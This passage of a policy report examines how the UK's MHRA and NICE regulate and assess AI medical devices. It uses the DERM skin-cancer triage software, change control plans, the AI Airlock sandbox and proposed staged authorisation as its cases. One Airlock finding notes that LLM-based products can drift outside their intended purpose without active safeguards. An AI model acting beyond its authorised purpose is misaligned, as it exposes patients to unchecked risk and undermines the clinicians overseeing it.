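- **Device status and class.** The MHRA's guidance had no mental health examples. It was hard to tell whether the rules covered an app for sleep, mood or stress, or a digital version of a self-help workbook.
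- **Evidence.** Developers needed clearer advice on how NICE's evidence standards framework applied to their products, and on suitable comparison groups and outcome measures.
- **Monitoring after sale.** The partners wanted to find out whether the data that NICE asks for during early use could help the MHRA to detect harm. They also considered monitoring reviews in app stores.
- **Public information.** Patients and clinicians needed help to choose safe and effective products from a crowded market.
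- **International alignment.** Regulators and assessment bodies in other countries faced similar problems, so the partners looked for approaches they could share.

Device status is a clear example of why the two bodies needed to work on this together. NICE assesses a product only if it has the regulatory approval it needs. If the MHRA decides that a self-help app is not a medical device, the app needs no approval, but the NHS may still want to offer it to patients. NICE then has to decide whether to evaluate a product that no device regulator has checked, and somebody has to manage the risks. Neither body can settle this alone, because the problem NICE faces results from the MHRA's decision about what counts as a medical device.

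By November 2024, the MHRA had completed research on what the public thought of these technologies and how they should be regulated. People with experience of mental health problems sat on the project board with staff from the MHRA, NICE and Wellcome. The partners planned to publish findings and guidance until the project ended in early 2026, along with training materials for developers, professionals and the public.

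The project gave developers of mental health software something closer to a shared view than the AI and Digital Regulations Service does, because NICE and the MHRA worked through the problems together. It was not designed to tell a company whether its planned trial would satisfy both bodies, and it did not settle how the law should treat these products. In May 2026, a few months after the project was due to end, the MHRA published the draft regulations that critics said would let the maker of an AI therapy chatbot certify its own product.

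### Why the medicines model may not transfer

In the aligned pathway for medicines, NICE works back from the expected date of marketing authorisation to decide when the company should submit its evidence and when the committee should meet. Most devices have no equivalent date, because the MHRA does not license them. This suggests that NICE could not simply extend the pathway to AI software, since there is usually no MHRA decision for its guidance to coincide with.

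NICE could in principle use the date on which an approved body expects to issue a certificate. This would be harder to organise because NICE, which has a data-sharing agreement with the MHRA, would need similar arrangements with each approved body, and with European bodies for products that enter the market with a CE mark. NICE also often assesses devices as a group. The 14 chest X-ray products in its 2023 assessment came from different companies and did not all reach the market on the same date.

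Another difficulty is getting early information about devices. Companies have to register a medicine on UK PharmaScan three years ahead to use the aligned pathway. NHS England acknowledged in 2024 that medicines had a clear pipeline of this kind, whereas information about medical technology was spread across separate databases. There are also far more devices than medicines, with an estimated two million kinds on the world market. NICE assesses so few of them that most AI products would have no NICE decision to bring forward.

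These obstacles matter much less for advice than for timing. A developer does not need a licensing date to ask which patients to study or what to compare the software with. An approved body would still make its own decision about the product, and the MHRA could not promise that the decision would match the advice. But the advice on medicines is not binding either, and companies still pay for it. Joint advice for a small number of higher-risk AI products looks feasible, although it would need staff, and the MHRA had only a handful of people working on AI devices in 2024.

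When the MHRA announced the medicines services in March 2026, it said it was also working with NICE on other projects, covering devices as well as medicines. It did not name them.

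## AI products that change after they are approved

Even if the MHRA's system and NICE reached their decisions on an AI product on the same day, each using the evidence available at the time, the maker might soon release a new version. The same version can also perform differently from one hospital to the next because the patients, cameras and staff differ. Both problems arise with a product for assessing suspected skin cancer, which the NHS can use for three years while its maker collects more evidence.

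### DERM and its three-year recommendation

When a GP suspects skin cancer, many NHS services photograph the lesion so that a dermatologist can assess it remotely. DERM, made by Skin Analytics, adds an algorithm that suggests a diagnosis from photographs staff take with a smartphone and a special lens. If it labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice on what to watch for. If it labels the lesion as cancer or pre-cancer, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case.

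DERM has a Class III CE mark, the highest class, and its intended purpose allows it to work with or without a clinician checking its results. NICE's committee at first wanted more research before the NHS used it, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*. The final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), was more favourable. It allows the NHS to use DERM in adults, and to pay for it from core funds, on several conditions:

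- DERM has the regulatory approval it needs, and has passed NHS England's own checks on digital technology.
- The company generates the evidence that NICE has asked for.
- A healthcare professional also reviews the lesions of people with black or brown skin.
- Somebody regularly monitors DERM's accuracy.

NICE has since renumbered the guidance without changing the recommendation, but it revised the list of missing evidence in March 2026. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) now lists two kinds of evidence as essential: DERM's effect on the service, including appointments, biopsies, costs and the time to a diagnosis, and its accuracy in people with black or brown skin. NICE has moved a third kind, a comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote assessment by dermatologists, from essential to supporting evidence.

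The committee's lay members disliked software discharging patients by itself. They preferred a face-to-face examination, feared missed cancers, and expected some patients to distrust the result and go back to their GP. In response, NHS England required informed consent and suggested that each site start with a clinician checking DERM's results, then use DERM without that check once local staff have confidence in it. This only partly addresses the concern, since autonomous use is still the goal. But the existing service also puts patients at risk. In 2023/24, 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people on the urgent pathway did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard.

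A respondent quoted in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* made the opposite objection, arguing that the committee had overlooked the melanomas and other serious skin cancers found on non-urgent pathways, where delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. NICE replied that it recognised the unmet need and had covered these points in the guidance.

### Different results in different places

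DERM's sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, was between 94% and 100% in the studies and NHS data that NICE considered. Its specificity, the share of non-cancer lesions it correctly clears, varied much more. Marsden and colleagues found a specificity of 45% in a 2023 study and 73% in a 2024 study, and the company assumed 42% in its economic model, based on real-world data. Dermatologists would have to review 27 of every 100 non-cancer lesions if specificity were 73%, and 58 if it were 42%.

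These studies differed in design and setting, so the figures do not measure how much DERM's performance varies between hospitals. Some variation is likely, though, because DERM depends on good photographs, and some sites use trained medical photographers while others use healthcare assistants. NICE wants the new studies to include sites that differ in who takes the photographs, their patients' ethnicity, their IT systems and their supply of dermatologists.

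Device law deals with this variation only in general terms. The Regulatory Horizons Council recommended that makers should have to show they had assessed and reduced the risk of AI performing poorly in new settings. The government replied in March 2025 that existing requirements already covered this, because makers must produce evidence for the product's intended use, according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025). It also accepted that makers should work with health institutions on evidence of safe performance. Results in a particular clinic are hard to predict from an intended purpose that covers adults across the country, so a hospital would still be wise to check its own.

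### An update halfway through

DERM's algorithm is fixed, so it does not retrain itself on new patients. The company can still release new versions, which already limits the evidence. The company had NHS data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747, about a third, came from hospital services using a recent version and had the final outcomes needed to calculate sensitivity.

Suppose that in November 2026, midway through the three years, the company retrained DERM on newer images so that it cleared more harmless lesions. Under device law, the first step would be to decide whether the change was "significant". If so, the product would need a new regulatory assessment, presumably by a European body because DERM has a CE mark.

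Great Britain has no formal guidance on which changes to an AI product count as significant. The MHRA tried out a draft flowchart at a workshop in February 2026, with NICE staff among the participants. The flowchart starts with whether the intended purpose has changed, then covers how the product or model has changed and what the impact is. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants thought adding training data from an already validated population might not be significant, but extending a product from adults to children probably would be. They also worried that a series of small updates, none significant alone, could together amount to a new product.

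A predetermined change control plan would set out, before the product went on sale, which updates the maker expected to make, the limits on them, and how the maker would test each one. An update within those limits could then go ahead without a full reassessment. A plan for DERM might allow retraining on the types of lesion DERM already recognises, provided each new version detected at least as many cancers as the last.

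The MHRA agreed its five guiding principles for these plans with the American and Canadian regulators, but in the workshop report it described its own guidance as high-level and not yet used in practice. After the draft device regulations appeared in May 2026, the trade network Medilink South West advised companies in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) to check whether their software processes could support such plans. British rules might not help DERM much while it relies on a CE mark, unless the European body accepts the same plan.

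Under standard 16 of NICE's framework, the buyer and the company should have agreed before the update how to track the product's performance. Under NICE's evidence plan for DERM, the company should also report which version it tested and how it will monitor the effects of future updates. If both were followed, a hospital would know that it had received a new version and could check whether its results had changed. But the framework is voluntary, so another hospital might have no such agreement.

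The NICE recommendation would probably still apply to the updated product, because it names DERM without specifying a version. The company would have to tell NICE promptly if the product changed significantly "in a way that affects the evidence generation process". NICE could withdraw the guidance if the data then seemed unlikely to fill the evidence gaps.

| Imagined update to DERM | Device law today | With a change control plan | NICE recommendation |
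|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more lesions of the same types in adults | May not be significant, depending on how the company validates it | Could go ahead within the agreed limits | Still applies, but the company may have to tell NICE |
| Retraining to improve accuracy in black or brown skin | Unclear, because these patients are already within the intended purpose | Unclear, as workshop participants disagreed about similar cases | Still applies, and a professional must still review these lesions |
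| Use in children | Probably significant, so needs reassessment | Outside the plan, because the intended purpose changes | Does not apply, as it covers adults only |

Device law and NICE could therefore treat the same update differently. A version that was just as safe but cleared more harmless lesions might fall within a change control plan. But it would change the product's effect on dermatologists' workload, which is one of the main things NICE wants measured over the three years. A plan could even make it harder for NICE to keep up with updates, because they would be easier to release and no reassessment would draw attention to them.

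Updates cause the most difficulty where evidence is already scarce. Stakeholders told NICE that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of skin cancer diagnoses in the UK. If each new version of DERM needed entirely new evidence, these patients would wait longest for proof that it works for them.

### Guidance for a particular version

NICE has commissioned advice on this problem from its Decision Support Unit, a group of academics based at the University of Sheffield. In *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment*, Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) use "frontier AI" to mean AI whose effects, risks and costs depend strongly on how an organisation sets it up and governs it, and which changes in meaningful ways after release. This differs from the usual sense of the largest or newest models. Their example is an assistant built into electronic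 patient records. What it does depends on which data it can access and whether clinicians must approve its output, and the supplier can alter it remotely. DERM fits the definition less well because its algorithm is fixed and its task is narrow.

Hill and colleagues call the main danger "evidence decay", where a study that was sound when NICE relied on it may no longer describe the software in use. Reviewing guidance at fixed intervals does not solve this, because a large update may come a month after one review and years before the next.

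Two of their 12 recommendations deal most directly with change. NICE would tie its guidance to a specific version, configuration and use, and state in advance which changes would trigger a review. It would also require a predetermined change control plan, or an equivalent written for health technology assessment. For DERM, the guidance might name the current version and require a review of any update that changed how many patients the software discharged.

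The authors also rank their proposals by how easily NICE could adopt them:

- **High feasibility:** justify the choice of comparator, reflect the costs of updates and monitoring in economic models, assess staff and software together, and require clearer disclosure of a product's limits.
- **Moderate feasibility:** tie guidance to a version, plan for evidence from UK practice, make conditional recommendations, and add a short checklist for frontier AI.
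- **Lower feasibility:** require a detailed specification of the system, require change plans, account for the practical costs of installing and maintaining AI, and build up NICE's own expertise.

The proposals aimed most directly at software that changes are therefore among the harder ones. NICE can hardly tie guidance to a version and configuration without a precise description of them, yet Hill and colleagues ranked the detailed specification in the lowest group. NICE could start by asking for a version number and a list of the main settings. It would also have to choose its review triggers carefully, because a review after every minor update would overwhelm its staff. NICE paid for the report but does not have to follow it.

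### What the AI Airlock has found

The MHRA has been studying the same difficulties with real products through the AI Airlock, its supervised testing scheme. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and identified three unresolved problems: keeping AI within its intended purpose, managing updates alongside post-sale monitoring, and measuring the performance of AI used in laboratory-type tests.

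The second phase, which ran until March 2026, took these up with seven products chosen from 51 applications. They included a tool that records consultations, a weight-loss chatbot, an NHS program that summarises patients' records, and software for sorting skin lesions photographed in pharmacies. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) sets out what the agency learned:

- Controlled tests did not adequately reproduce how products perform in real use, so companies should design their monitoring from the start.
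- Human oversight can weaken over time, because people check the output less closely once they have seen the software get things right.
- Products built on large language models can start to do things outside their intended purpose if they lack active safeguards.
- A change in performance can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients, so makers need limits based on clinical importance.

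The finding on oversight is directly relevant to DERM. NICE relies on a second reader to protect people with black or brown skin. In a study of two NHS trusts, Thomas and colleagues (2023) found that second readers overturned DERM's decision in 40% to 50% of the cases it had marked for discharge. If second readers came to trust the software more, that protection could weaken even though the requirement for a second reader stayed the same. In its plan, NICE suggests that the company track how often DERM and clinicians disagree. This could reveal such a shift, but disagreement could also fall because the software had improved.

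NICE sits on the Airlock's committee of experts with approved bodies, the NHS and other regulators. This lets it contribute to discussions about the rules, but the Airlock does not produce a NICE recommendation for the products in it. Seven products is a small sample, and the MHRA selected them because they raised difficult regulatory questions, so their problems may not be typical of medical AI.

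Those involved most consistently asked for clearer guidance based on lessons from the programme. The MHRA's first recommendation was to write guidance on change control plans. The health department is funding the third phase for three years from April 2026, and applications opened in October. This phase will focus on monitoring products after sale and managing them safely throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026).

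### The National Commission and staged authorisation

The MHRA set up the National Commission in September 2025. HTN reported that in the Commission's research, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done about monitoring after sale. People with strong views are more likely to answer a call for evidence, so these figures are a poor guide to general opinion, but they fit what the MHRA found in the Airlock.

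In September 2026, the Commission made 44 recommendations that shift attention from a single check before sale to the whole life of a product. It argued that AI needs regular updates to stay safe and that the current framework makes these difficult, so it asked the MHRA for a way to authorise planned changes in advance. This would address companies' complaint that even a limited update can lead to a full reassessment. In return, companies would face tougher enforcement, including fines.

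Patients told the Commission they wanted to know when AI was being used in their care. The Commission recommended a "proportionate approach" to informing them, according to the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*. The Commission also wanted patients to have a route to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. In its October response, the government promised to work on redress and patient involvement, but many practical details are still to come. Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, gives spring 2027 as the deadline for a full implementation plan.

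The MHRA is due to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by the end of December 2026, and in 2027 it will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The government has agreed only to "explore" staged authorisation.

Under staged authorisation, a promising product would enter the NHS before it was fully authorised. Only healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI would use it, with extra safeguards, while the maker gathered the evidence needed for full authorisation. In HTN's summary of the Commission's proposals, the MHRA, the health department and healthcare providers all have tasks, but NICE has none. The summary may well have left out a role for NICE. Even so, staged authorisation would overlap so much with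 NICE's early use assessments that NICE and the MHRA would need to plan for it.

### One set of NHS data for two decisions

Staged authorisation and early use assessment both let the NHS use a product while evidence about it is incomplete, but the missing evidence differs between the two.

| | Staged authorisation (proposed) | Early use assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at the start | Partial | The product must have the approval it needs |
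| Main uncertainty | Whether the product is safe and performs well enough for full authorisation | Whether it benefits patients and the NHS at a reasonable cost |
| Who can use it | Providers that show they are ready | NHS services that meet NICE's conditions |
| Decision at the end | Full authorisation | Whether to recommend routine use |

If NICE treated the first stage of authorisation as "appropriate regulatory approval", a company could collect data for full authorisation and for NICE at the same time. Otherwise, it might spend several years collecting data for full authorisation and then up to three more collecting it for NICE, by which time the software could have changed repeatedly.

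The same data could meet many of both bodies' needs. NICE already accepts that some of the evidence on DERM may come from the monitoring that device law requires of its maker. Both bodies would want to know how many cancers DERM finds and misses, whether this differs by skin tone, and which version produced each result. But monitoring the hospitals that use DERM cannot show what would have happened without it. NICE therefore proposes comparing them with similar services that do not use it, or comparing the same service before and after DERM is introduced. NICE also needs data on costs, biopsies and staff time, which a safety regulator has less reason to collect.

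These additions would be much easier to plan at the start than to reconstruct later. Some of what they need already exists. NHS England has set up an independent group to oversee the DERM data, and the Airlock has examined whether the NHS's Federated Data Platform could help monitor the record-summarising program.

Missed cancers would be the hardest part to measure, because if DERM wrongly clears a melanoma, the patient goes home without a biopsy and the error may not be discovered for months. NICE suggests using data from the national cancer registry. Linking registry records to DERM's results, and to the software version that produced them, would help the MHRA spot a dangerous update and help NICE judge whether its recommendation still held.
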